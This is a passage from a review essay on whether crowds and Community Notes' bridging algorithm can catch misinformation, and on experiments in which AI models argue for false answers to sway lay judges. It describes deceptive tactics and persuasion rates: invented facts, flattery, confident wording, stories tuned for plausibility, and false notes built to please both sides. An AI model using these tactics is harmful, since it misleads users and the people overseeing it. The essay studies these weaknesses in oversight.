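The fifth experiment suggests why. A browser extension recorded people's Google searches and the results. When people searched for a false story by pasting in its headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included the full phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable result, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned none. Aslett and colleagues use the term "data voids" for topics or phrases on which the search engine finds little except the rumour and its repetitions. Belief in false stories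 rose among people whose results included a sizeable share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only highly reliable ones. People chose their own search terms, though, so the sites may not have caused the whole difference.

The two teams' results can both be true. Resnick and colleagues used correlation, which a general rise in belief doesn't affect. In Aslett's first and fifth experiments, true stories gained more believers than false ones, so the crowd could have become better at ranking stories even while more people believed each false one. In the three before-and-after experiments, false stories gained more, so searching made the crowd worse at telling the two apart. Resnick's raters also judged older articles, many of them from mainstream outlets. The rise in belief was modest. In Aslett's first experiment, belief in the average false story rose from about 30% to 36%, so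 most people still didn't believe it, and a majority vote would change only on stories that were already close.

### Rating publishers instead of stories

A platform can ask people which publishers they trust instead of judging each story. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation*, surveyed about 2,000 Americans on their trust in 60 news sources. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the crowd's trust ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. All but one of the mainstream outlets scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake news site.

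The crowd did much worse when Pennycook and Rand excluded people who had never heard of the source. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) offer a likely reason in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*. People overwhelmingly distrust sites they don't recognise, and those who do recognise a fake news site are more likely to read and believe it. Ratings from people who had never heard of a fake news site therefore lowered its score. The same distrust also lowers the scores of good publishers that few people know.

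Epstein and colleagues tested whether raters would answer dishonestly if their answers had consequences. They told half of their 984 participants that Facebook would receive the overall results and that trusted sites would reach more users. The two parties' ratings moved slightly further apart, as one would expect if some people were answering strategically. But the distortions were about equal on both sides and cancelled out, so the crowd's correlation with fact-checkers hardly changed (0.88, against 0.87 among participants who hadn't been told). Raters on a real platform might try harder to skew the results, though, and political balance doesn't protect against a message that persuades both sides.

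Martel and colleagues reviewed this literature in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and found strong correlations between crowds and fact-checkers across different designs, sets of stories and groups of participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, they said that as few as 20 people can be enough, but warned that a popular belief can be wrong and that political groups can coordinate their ratings. Three of the four reviewers had also worked on the study of Facebook's 207 articles. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, list later studies that confirmed the finding on other platforms and in other countries. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares crowd workers with two fact-checking organisations, PolitiFact in the United States and RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia. Workers agreed with the experts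 to a similar degree whether they rated truthfulness on a scale of three, six or 100 levels, except that the 100-level scale gave different results on the Australian statements.

### What raters go by

Allen and colleagues' raters had about half a minute to judge a claim from a headline and a sentence. They can't have known whether most of the events had happened, so they must have relied largely on plausibility, meaning how well a claim fits what a person already believes.

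How well lay people can judge a claim by its plausibility depends on the claim. Allen and colleagues give two examples. Anyone can tell that "the earth is round" is true and "the earth is a cube" is false, but few people could say whether the maximum depth of the Pacific is 34,000 or 36,000 feet. They report that most of the headlines in their own study were implausible, which would have made the false ones easier to catch.

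Knowing the publisher also raised the crowd's correlation with fact-checkers by 0.03 to 0.06. The researchers think this helps mainly when a publisher's reputation and a headline's plausibility conflict, as when a trusted newspaper reports something bizarre. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) found that people rated headlines that matched their politics about two points more accurate on a scale from 0 to 10. Resnick and colleagues cite research in which journalists tended to leave an article and check what others had written about it and its author, whereas students and even history professors paid more attention to the article itself.

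Plausibility is a useful cue only while false claims tend to be less plausible than true ones. Suppose half the stories in a set are true, and 80% of the true stories sound plausible but only 20% of the false ones do. A crowd that judges only by plausibility will get 80% of the stories right. If someone rewrites the false stories so that 80% of them sound plausible too, the same crowd, judging the same way, will get only 50% right and will accept four out of five false stories.

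A capable language model is well suited to this rewriting. It can't change what raters already know, but it can choose a claim outside their knowledge, adjust the numbers until they seem reasonable, and adopt the tone of a source they trust. It can also produce many versions and keep the one that test readers find most believable. Godel's team noted that the analogy with Galton's contest is weak here, because an ox gains nothing by hiding its weight. None of the experiments above let an author revise a false story in response to raters' reactions, so they don't show how far a crowd's accuracy would fall.

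Searching for evidence should make raters rely less on plausibility, but a persuader can prepare for those searches. Resnick and colleagues warned in 2021 that if platforms came to rely on crowd ratings, propagandists might plant "corroborating evidence" and link to it so that it ranked higher in search results. Searching for an unusual phrase like "engineered famine" can lead raters straight to the planted evidence.

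### Cheap, fast and trusted?

Supporters of crowds can reply that most posts would otherwise go unchecked. Allen and colleagues paid about 90 cents per article for ten raters. Resnick and colleagues estimated that raters who searched could match a single journalist for about $4. Half of the Resnick team's batches of 18 ratings were complete within 20 hours. Allen and colleagues add that critics can't accuse a politically balanced crowd of liberal bias.

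*Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, found that people generally trust professionals more than crowds, although crowds are faster and can cover more posts. *Trust the crowd* (Phan Vu and Saling, 2026), an experiment with 102 people, found that crowdsourced fact-checks lowered confidence in false posts as effectively as expert ones did, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

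Both Allen's and Godel's teams think crowds should work alongside other methods. Facebook tried this with Community Review, in which paid laypeople picked out suspicious posts and professional fact-checkers made the final judgment. Laypeople in that role don't need to be as accurate as the fact-checkers, who will catch their false alarms. But the fact-checkers never see a false story that the crowd finds plausible. On Community Notes, volunteers already tend not to address such claims.

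## Community Notes: requiring agreement across political divides

Users of X write and rate Community Notes, and an algorithm, rather than a professional fact-checker, uses the ratings to decide which notes the public sees. The algorithm is a form of *bridging*, meaning it counts support for a note only to the extent that the support comes from people who usually disagree.

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in the United States in 2021 under the name Birdwatch and extended it worldwide in 2023. Meta has since replaced its American fact-checking partnership with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and YouTube and TikTok have tried similar features. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in September 2026. The public can't see the notes during this test,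 and Meta still works with professional fact-checkers there, according to *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026). *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reports that this work may not continue for long.

### From ratings to a verdict

New members can rate notes but cannot write them until their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict of helpful or not helpful, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes.

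Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model that X's engineers built to interpret these numbers. It predicts the rating r that user u will give note n:

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of this particular rater.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
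- iₙ is the note's helpfulness after the other terms have explained what they can.

The algorithm estimates every term from the ratings alone, without any data on who is on the left or the right. It searches for the values that best predict the ratings, so two people who keep disagreeing end up at opposite ends of the scale.

The search also penalises large values, and does so five times as heavily for iₙ as for fₙ. If a note's support could come from either its general helpfulness or its appeal to one side, the model therefore tends to attribute it to the latter. One more "helpful" rating from a rater on that side can even lower iₙ.

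X displays a note when iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets some further conditions (Laprevotte, *Needs More Ratings*, 2026). X refits the model every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks before it locks. During that time, a displayed note can disappear as more ratings come in (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026).

### A worked example with three notes

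Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), raters on the left sit at fᵤ = 1 and raters on the right at fᵤ = −1. Leave out the penalties for now. Three notes might then score as follows:

| Note | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | iₙ | fₙ | Displayed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, and only the left likes it | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | No |
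| True, and both sides like it | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Yes |
| False but persuasive, and both sides like it | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Yes |

Here iₙ is the midpoint of the two sides' averages, minus μ, and fₙ is half the gap between them. The number of raters on each side affects neither value, which is the main difference from a majority vote. If 950 of the partisan note's 1,000 raters were on the left, about 86% of all raters would call it helpful, enough to meet the 84% threshold X used until February 2022. Under bridging, iₙ stays at 0.20 and the note stays hidden.

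The model scores notes using only their ratings, so a true note and a persuasive false one with identical ratings get identical scores. If raters on both sides raise their ratings of a note by the same amount, the note's score, iₙ, rises by that amount too. Suppose both sides would give a false note an average rating of 0.5, so that iₙ is 0.2. If better writing raises everyone's rating by 0.25, iₙ rises to 0.45 and X displays the note.

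Bridging therefore filters out partisan error but not error that both sides share. On a physics question like those in Jones and colleagues' experiments, there may be no partisan error. The viewpoint terms would then explain very little, and the rule would amount to an average rating corrected for lenient raters.

### Can a false note please both sides?

Supporters of bridging can reply that few false claims appeal to both parties. A note that flatters the left also has to persuade readers on the right who are looking for its mistakes. Suppose a false note has a 30% chance of winning over each side and a true note has an 80% chance. If each side's verdict is independent of the other's, the false note wins over both 9% of the time and the true one 64% of the time. Requiring approval from both sides instead of one therefore raises the true note's advantage from about 2.7 times the false note's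 chance of success to about seven times.

This extra protection depends on the two sides being fooled for different reasons. If a note fools both for the same reason, such as an invented statistic that neither can check, then a note that persuades one side will probably persuade the other. In the extreme case, both sides are always fooled together, so the false note succeeds 30% of the time and requiring them to agree adds no protection.

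The best evidence for the reply comes from audits of real notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites an audit in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate, and a comparison in which Birdwatch notes agreed with professional fact-checks much more often than they disagreed.

An audit of displayed notes can't show how much of that accuracy is due to the algorithm. If 95% of the notes that volunteers write are accurate, a random selection of them would also be about 95% accurate. To measure how much bridging contributes, an audit would also have to cover the notes it kept hidden.

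Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared notes from before and after X dropped the 84% rule. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the evaluators judged helpfulness rather than accuracy. The change did seem to affect the raters, who became less clearly divided into two opposing camps, although they also rated each other's notes more negatively. Because much else about the platform changed in those months, Bertani and colleagues don't claim that the new algorithm caused this.

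X's own researchers tested the algorithm in survey experiments and found that people from different parties rated the notes it chose as more helpful than those chosen by the older rule. Notes also made readers less likely to agree with the misleading posts. But Wojcik and colleagues warned that large groups of users might rate a misleading note as helpful if it fitted what they already believed. X now allows AI systems to write notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), including several X employees, raise the same concern about polished, neutral-sounding notes from these systems.

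None of these studies tested notes written to be false but agreeable to both sides. The 97% figure comes from notes by people who were mostly trying to correct something, and it may not hold for notes written by a capable persuader.

### Few notes appear, and most appear late

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by March 2025. Among notes that called a post misleading and had enough ratings to analyse, 12% were shown publicly. Raters agreed that another 3% were unhelpful, and the remaining 85% never received a verdict. Using data up to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the displayed share was about 10% and had been falling since May 2024.

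Bouchaud and Ramaciotti calculated that half of the notes X displayed in early 2025 appeared more than 15 hours after the post. About ten of those hours passed before anyone wrote the note. Other researchers, cited by Bertani and colleagues, found an average delay of 26 hours, while half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours.

The delay matters because early notes reduce a post's spread more than late ones. Wack and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Slaughter and colleagues, who used similar posts without notes to estimate how each noted post would otherwise have spread. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, reposts fell by 46% and likes by 44%. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut reposts by about half, while those that took longer than 47 hours had little effect.

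The delay removes most of this benefit, as a rough calculation shows. Laprevotte cites research that found notes appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had already occurred. A 46% cut in the remaining 20% lowers the total by about 9%. Only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, so the average reduction across all such posts is just over 1%. These figures come from different samples and leave out posts that authors delete after receiving a note, but they are consistent with another result Laprevotte cites, that the programme's roll-out had only a limited effect on total engagement with misinformation.

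Meta's version displays an even smaller share of its notes, 6% according to a March 2026 assessment by the company's Oversight Board that Laprevotte cites. In its September announcement, Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors, 50,000 notes, and 200 million Americans who saw a note in July. Mündges quotes and criticises these figures. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the United States. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and already labelled twice as many posts a day as its former fact-checking programme had.

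### Topics that divide the raters

A true note that only one side likes gets the same score as the partisan false note in the example. One would therefore expect bridging to hide many accurate notes on divisive subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked this for four elections, using notes from the month before each vote to the week after it:

| Election | Share of election notes displayed | Share of all notes displayed |
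| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X displayed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Among posts with proposed notes, X displayed a note on fewer than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign and 3% of those by Elon Musk.

Election notes might also be worse than other notes, which would justify some of the gap. But even easily refuted claims can go uncorrected. In June 2026, a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch of ballots. Contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared because raters couldn't agree on facts that anyone could have verified, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral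 Election*.

Wack and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never displayed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 American election. That is a serious loss, but the report also offers some support for bridging. X displayed 26% of accurate election notes, compared with 6.9% of all election notes, so accuracy seems to help a note gain agreement from both sides. The figures come from different samples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

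The effect of bridging also depends on which disagreements the algorithm detects, because it places viewpoints on a single scale. In all 13 countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined, this scale matched the main political divide among X users. *Two Fault Lines* tested whether the algorithm was overlooking a second divide. Adding that divide to the model didn't raise the scores of the notes that had seemed disadvantaged, some of which may simply have been less helpful.

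X's incentives may discourage people from rating divisive notes. Members earn the right to write notes through a score called Rating Impact, which rewards ratings that match the eventual verdict. This gives them a reason to predict what others will say, although Condorcet's argument depends on people judging for themselves. It also gives them a reason to avoid notes that may never reach a verdict. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that notes on controversial subjects became less likely to reach the public after X introduced the score.

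### Claims that are hard to check

Even when raters don't divide along party lines, they may not make the effort to check a claim. Wack and colleagues collected 2,250 posts about COVID-19 vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, each with at least one proposed note. They then asked 382 Americans how believable each post's claim was and how difficult it would be to check, with two people assigned to each post. The posts considered easiest to check had a 9.3% chance of displaying a note, compared with 5.0% for the hardest.

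Volunteers wrote about as many notes for the hard claims as for the easy ones, but the notes on hard claims received fewer ratings. The best-supported note on one of the hardest posts received almost 25 fewer ratings than the best-supported note on one of the easiest. The number of "not helpful" ratings didn't rise, so raters seem to have left these notes unrated rather than objected to them.

The algorithm's penalty on large values explains why missing ratings do so much damage. Laprevotte shows that it has the same effect as giving every new note about nine imaginary ratings of zero. If a note has k real ratings, and on average they exceed what the other terms predict by d, then approximately

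iₙ = d × k/(k + 9)

For the true note in the example, d is 0.5. With 50 ratings, its iₙ is 0.42 and X displays it. With 25 equally favourable ratings, its iₙ is 0.37 and the note stays hidden. It needs 36 such ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undisplayed notes that met every other condition of X's main model, and found that a third would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many will never get those ratings. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no more usable ratings after their first day.

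Claims that are hard to check are less likely to display a note, and they are also the most likely to deceive people. On a five-point scale of believability, the survey participants rated the easiest claims 1.7 on average and the hardest 2.8. Posts that were both believable and hard to check displayed a note 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the easy ones.

Raters might have had a good reason to avoid the harder claims if those claims were more often true. To test this, Wack and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, check all the posts using web searches, and passed the uncertain cases to the newer GPT-5. The harder claims weren't significantly more likely to be true.

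The study has other weaknesses. Two people who rated the same post barely agreed on how difficult it was, although such noise usually hides a relationship rather than creating one. Notes on harder claims also contained fewer links, which may have made them less convincing. The sample left out deleted posts, and authors are more likely to delete a post once it carries a note.

If the finding holds more widely, an AI-written falsehood can escape correction by looking like too much trouble to check, even if it doesn't persuade Community Notes raters of anything.

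### Volunteers who leave

More than 1.4 million people had written or rated a note on X by June 2026, but a much smaller group writes most of what the public sees. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that, since 2024, the most active 1% of authors had written 36% of the helpful notes. Many authors also stop writing. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

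The low publication rate may discourage volunteers from writing again, but a test of this was inconclusive. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared volunteers whose first note fell just short of the 0.40 threshold with those whose first note just passed it. Luck largely decides which notes near the threshold appear, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Publication raised the chance of writing a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 24. Laprevotte cites the study as evidence of a strong effect, but the updated analysis doesn't support that.

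### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes that X compare new notes with those it has already published. The rule uses eight measurements, four for each side of the political scale: how strongly raters support a note, how strongly they oppose it, how many have rated it, and how many of those hold views far from the centre. A note qualifies if it does at least as well on all eight as five or more notes that X has published, and if no note that X has rejected does at least as well as it on all eight. It also needs a minimum level of support, and must still qualify if one strongly negative rating is added.

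Laprevotte applied the new rule to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It selected 105,019 notes, while X displayed 91,670. Its selection included about three-quarters of the notes X displayed and 36,000 that X had left hidden. When both methods chose a note, the new rule typically did so about an hour sooner.

Laprevotte measured quality using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. These raters called the additional notes helpful 86% of the time. That was about the same as for the notes that only X had chosen, but lower than the 91% for all the notes X displayed.

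The proposal makes publication depend less on the number of ratings, so it might help some notes on hard-to-check claims get published. But it still measures quality by approval, so a false note that persuaded both sides would also pass. Once X had published that note, it could serve as a precedent for others.

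## How far AI persuasion moves individual lay judges

Researchers have also tested lay judges against an AI system instructed to argue for an answer that the researchers know to be false. This is a harder test than judging news stories or Community Notes. An argument's *persuasion effect* is the change it causes in judges' verdicts, whether the argument is true or false.

### People who started out right

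In their third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, Jones and colleagues gave the AI a harder task than in their first. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and GPT-4.5 always argued for the wrong answer. Some students discussed the question with the model for up to five minutes, while others saw a single line saying the wrong answer was correct, with no argument.

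Among students who had received no feedback on the AI's earlier advice, the conversation changed 44% of answers and the single line changed about 17%. Most of the conversation's effect therefore came from the argument, and less came from knowing that an AI had given an answer.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using adults recruited online. When the assigned answer was false, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of the people who had started out right, and the human advisors persuaded 33%. Each figure comes from only 60 or 70 people. The paper's headline comparison, 83% for AI and 65% for humans, is less useful here because it mixes true and false answers and includes conversations in which the two sides agreed from the start.

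Jones and colleagues don't calculate how these rates would affect a vote, but the earlier formula for voters who copy a mistaken opinion leader also applies here. Suppose the AI persuades a share s of the judges who start out right to switch to the wrong answer, and those who start out wrong stay wrong, which seems likely when the AI agrees with them. The majority is then right only if more than 1/(2(1 − s)) of the judges start out right.

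| Who argued for the false answer | Share of initially correct judges who switched | Share who must start out right for a correct majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, one line without an argument | 17% | 60% |
| Human advisor | 33% | 75% |
| GPT-4.5, in conversation | 44% | 89% |
| GPT-5, in conversation | 63% | Even 100% is not enough |

The first and third rows come from the third experiment, in which people got no feedback. The other two rows come from the fourth experiment, in which people learned after each conversation whether they had been right.

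A real panel might do worse than the table suggests, because some of its members would be unsure. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 persuaded about 89% of students on the question they felt least sure of. But these rates are averages over many questions, and some false answers are hard to defend. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, it stopped arguing for that answer in 54% of conversations.

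### Judges with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect. In the study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions, drawn from a set of 54 on general knowledge and short-term forecasts, and were rewarded for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money by talking them into an assigned answer. Each persuader argued for the right answer on about half of the questions and for the wrong one on the rest.

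People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude's false arguments lowered this to 55.1%, a loss of about one in five correct answers. That proportion is far below the rates in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Payment for accuracy, which Jones and colleagues didn't offer, may have made people more careful. The questions were also easier, since Jones and colleagues' students averaged 49% before any conversation.

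Two of Liu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often a majority vote would have been wrong, though the averages don't show how the majority would have voted on each question. People working alone were right 70.2% of the time on average, and on 12 of the 54 questions more than 90% of them were right. Both figures fit a simple curve in which the proportion of questions that fewer than a fraction x of people answer correctly is x^2.36. At x = 0.5 this gives 0.2, so the majority of a large crowd without a persuader would be wrong on about a fifth of the questions.

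Now suppose that a false argument converts the same proportion of would-be correct judges on every question, and that a true argument converts the same proportion of would-be wrong ones. The last column below gives the resulting estimates, which are not Liu and colleagues' own:

| Condition | Average individual accuracy | Estimated share of questions with a correct majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working alone | 70% | 80% |
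| Human arguing for the true answer | 78% | 93% |
| Claude arguing for the true answer | 82% | 99% |
| Human arguing for the false answer | 62% | 74% |
| Claude arguing for the false answer | 55% | 65% |

By this estimate, Claude's false arguments would raise the share of majorities that are wrong from a fifth to about a third. The crowd would still do better than the average individual. The true share could be higher or lower if Claude were more effective on some questions than on others.

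The estimate also depends on which questions are included. Without the 12 easiest questions, people chose Claude's false answer 50.2% of the time, so a majority might well have been wrong on about half of the remaining 42. Without the forecasting questions, whose answers nobody could know at the time, they chose it 40% of the time.

In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The model's false arguments lowered accuracy from 75% to 58%, about as much as Claude's had.

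### False explanations

An AI can also mislead people without a conversation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 Americans rate either news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, people saw an AI's verdict and could revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some people saw only "true" or "false", while others also read a short explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

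Calling a false headline true raised belief in it by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. Calling a true headline false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Whether shifts of this size would reverse a majority depends on how many people crossed the middle of the scale, which can't be determined from these averages.

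False explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Some of this gap may come from people's starting views rather than from falsehood being more persuasive, because people who already lean towards the truth have little room to move further towards it.

People were less likely to believe a false headline when the verdict did not follow from the explanation. Lay judges can therefore spot some bad reasoning, but this is weak protection when a model's reasoning is valid and its facts are invented.

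The trivia results need some caution. One of the paper's examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the boxes are orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This mistake doesn't affect the headline results, which come from a separate group of participants.

### Errors that nobody intended

Judges can also go wrong when the AI isn't trying to mislead them. In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, knowing it was usually but not always right, and could revise their answers. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

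People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer, since the model was right on 75% of the questions.

Each of the 192 people had one question on which the model's own answer was wrong. Only 72 got that question right, so about 62% ended up wrong, even though nobody had told the model to deceive them. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. On the questions where the model's own answer was right, the paper's totals imply that about 82% of people finished with the right answer.

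If the rates on individual questions were close to these averages, a large panel would side with the model's own answer almost every time. The panel's verdicts would be about 75% accurate, better than a single judge's 71%. But the panel would provide no check on the model, because it would approve the wrong answers along with the right ones.

Knowing about a bonus made no significant difference, but this was a weak test of incentives. The researchers offered £6 to anyone whose questioning strategy raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by at least ten percentage points when the model imitated it. Nobody earned the bonus, and it didn't directly reward correct answers.

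In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check an AI's answers online. People became more confident in the answers after checking them, even when the answers were wrong. Aslett and colleagues similarly found that searching can increase belief in false news.

### What works on people

Jones and colleagues had an AI label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When AI advisors argued for a false answer, they made false statements 94% of the time and almost never misled people with true statements alone. They also used mathematics less often than when they argued for a true answer. In principle, a judge with a reliable reference book could have caught many of the false statements, but the researchers had told participants not to use outside sources. Liu and colleagues also banned web searches and AI tools, so both experiments tested people who had to rely on what they already knew.

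The link between flattery and success remained when Jones and colleagues looked only at the AI's first message and controlled for how the person had opened the conversation. That makes it less likely that the AI was merely complimenting people who had already agreed, but only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show whether flattery caused the success. Flattery isn't essential, since GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

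Confident language may explain part of Claude's advantage in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than the human persuaders did, and people were more likely to accept answers from persuaders who used them. Claude also wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the human persuaders.

Human advisors had particular trouble defending claims they didn't believe. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, some advisors had chosen the right answer themselves and then had to talk someone else out of it. They succeeded only 26% of the time. Even when arguing for the truth, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 did so in about 5% of its conversations.

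Newer models have since overtaken all those used in these experiments. On the questions given to both models, GPT-4.5 gave up in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, while GPT-5 never did. That change would make a persuader harder to resist.

### Who resists

Self-rated expertise gave the students in Jones and colleagues' study no detectable protection against AI persuasion. Those who rated themselves highly in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly beforehand, but the AI persuaded them about as often as it persuaded the rest. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a false explanation. Neither study measured real expertise, which may protect people better.

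Students who scored one standard deviation higher on a measure of how much they enjoy mental effort were about four percentage points harder to persuade. A difference that small would rarely change a majority verdict.

Confidence helped more, at least among people who started out right. Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference for people who started out wrong, and an organiser who doesn't know the answer can't tell the two groups apart. On these deliberately tricky questions, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

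### Learning to distrust the AI

People can learn that an AI is unreliable if someone tells them when it has been wrong. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or no feedback. With feedback, GPT-4.5 talked 67% of students out of their most confident correct answer if its previous four pieces of advice had been right, and 21% if all four had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

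Liu and colleagues found that people got somewhat better at resisting Claude's false answers over the ten-question quiz. The share who accepted them fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while Claude's true answers remained just as persuasive. After people firmly rejected a false answer, they were also less likely to follow Claude's later advice. The quiz was easier than Jones and colleagues' questions, so people may have been better able to catch Claude's mistakes.

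An organiser who recruits a fresh panel for every question loses this benefit, because the AI is most persuasive with new judges. On the first question, Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 points, compared with under eight across the whole quiz. Experienced judges would be harder to fool, but only if somebody could tell them the right answers to earlier questions. In AI oversight, that is often impossible for the questions that most need a panel.

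The effects of persuasion may also fade, but neither Jones and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues followed up with their participants. Even if people changed their minds back after a few days, that would not help a panel that votes straight after reading the argument.

### When the AI argues for the truth

AI arguments can also correct mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite research by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In Liu and colleagues' own quiz, Claude's true arguments raised accuracy from 70% to 82%.

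By the estimates in the second table, Claude's arguments would make a large crowd more accurate overall if Claude argued for the true answer on more than about 45% of questions. The AI systems people normally use are right more often than that, so a panel may well do better on average with their arguments than without them. But people who use a panel to oversee an AI want to catch its errors, and the AI's arguments make the panel less accurate when the AI is wrong.

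Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage among confident people. In the first conversation of each experiment, when participants were about 90% confident and the AI had no track record, it persuaded 82% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the true answer and 60% when it argued for the false one. On the final questions, where average confidence was lower, the gap shrank to three points, 81% against 78%.

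An advantage of this kind doesn't guarantee a correct majority. If an AI converts 82% of doubters when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, most of a large crowd that starts out evenly split will end up on the AI's side either way. Jones and colleagues point out that the advantage may come from models arguing better for answers they would have given anyway, rather than from the truth itself. If so, it would disappear wherever a model's own answer was wrong.

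### Results question by question

Researchers usually want to know how persuasive a model is on average, so they rarely report the share of questions on which most judges ended up wrong.

Jones and colleagues come closest to showing how a whole panel would have voted, with a chart of how often advisors succeeded on each question. But the success rates combine arguments for true and false answers, and people discussed only questions selected according to their own earlier answers and confidence. Recchia and colleagues collected 768 answers to 192 questions, or four per question, which is far too few to estimate the majority answer.

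Two teams have put data online that anyone could use to count how often the majority was wrong, without running a new experiment. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, about 33 people heard Claude argue for the false answer on each question. The margin of error for each question's accuracy would be up to 17 percentage points, small enough to identify the clearest majorities. Danry and colleagues have about 107 ratings for each headline with a false explanation, which would cut the margin to about nine points.

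## When persuasion makes many judges err together

A large crowd can reach the right verdict even if an AI fools nearly half its members, as long as it fools them independently. Pooling judgments therefore depends heavily on its second premise, that judges mostly don't share errors.

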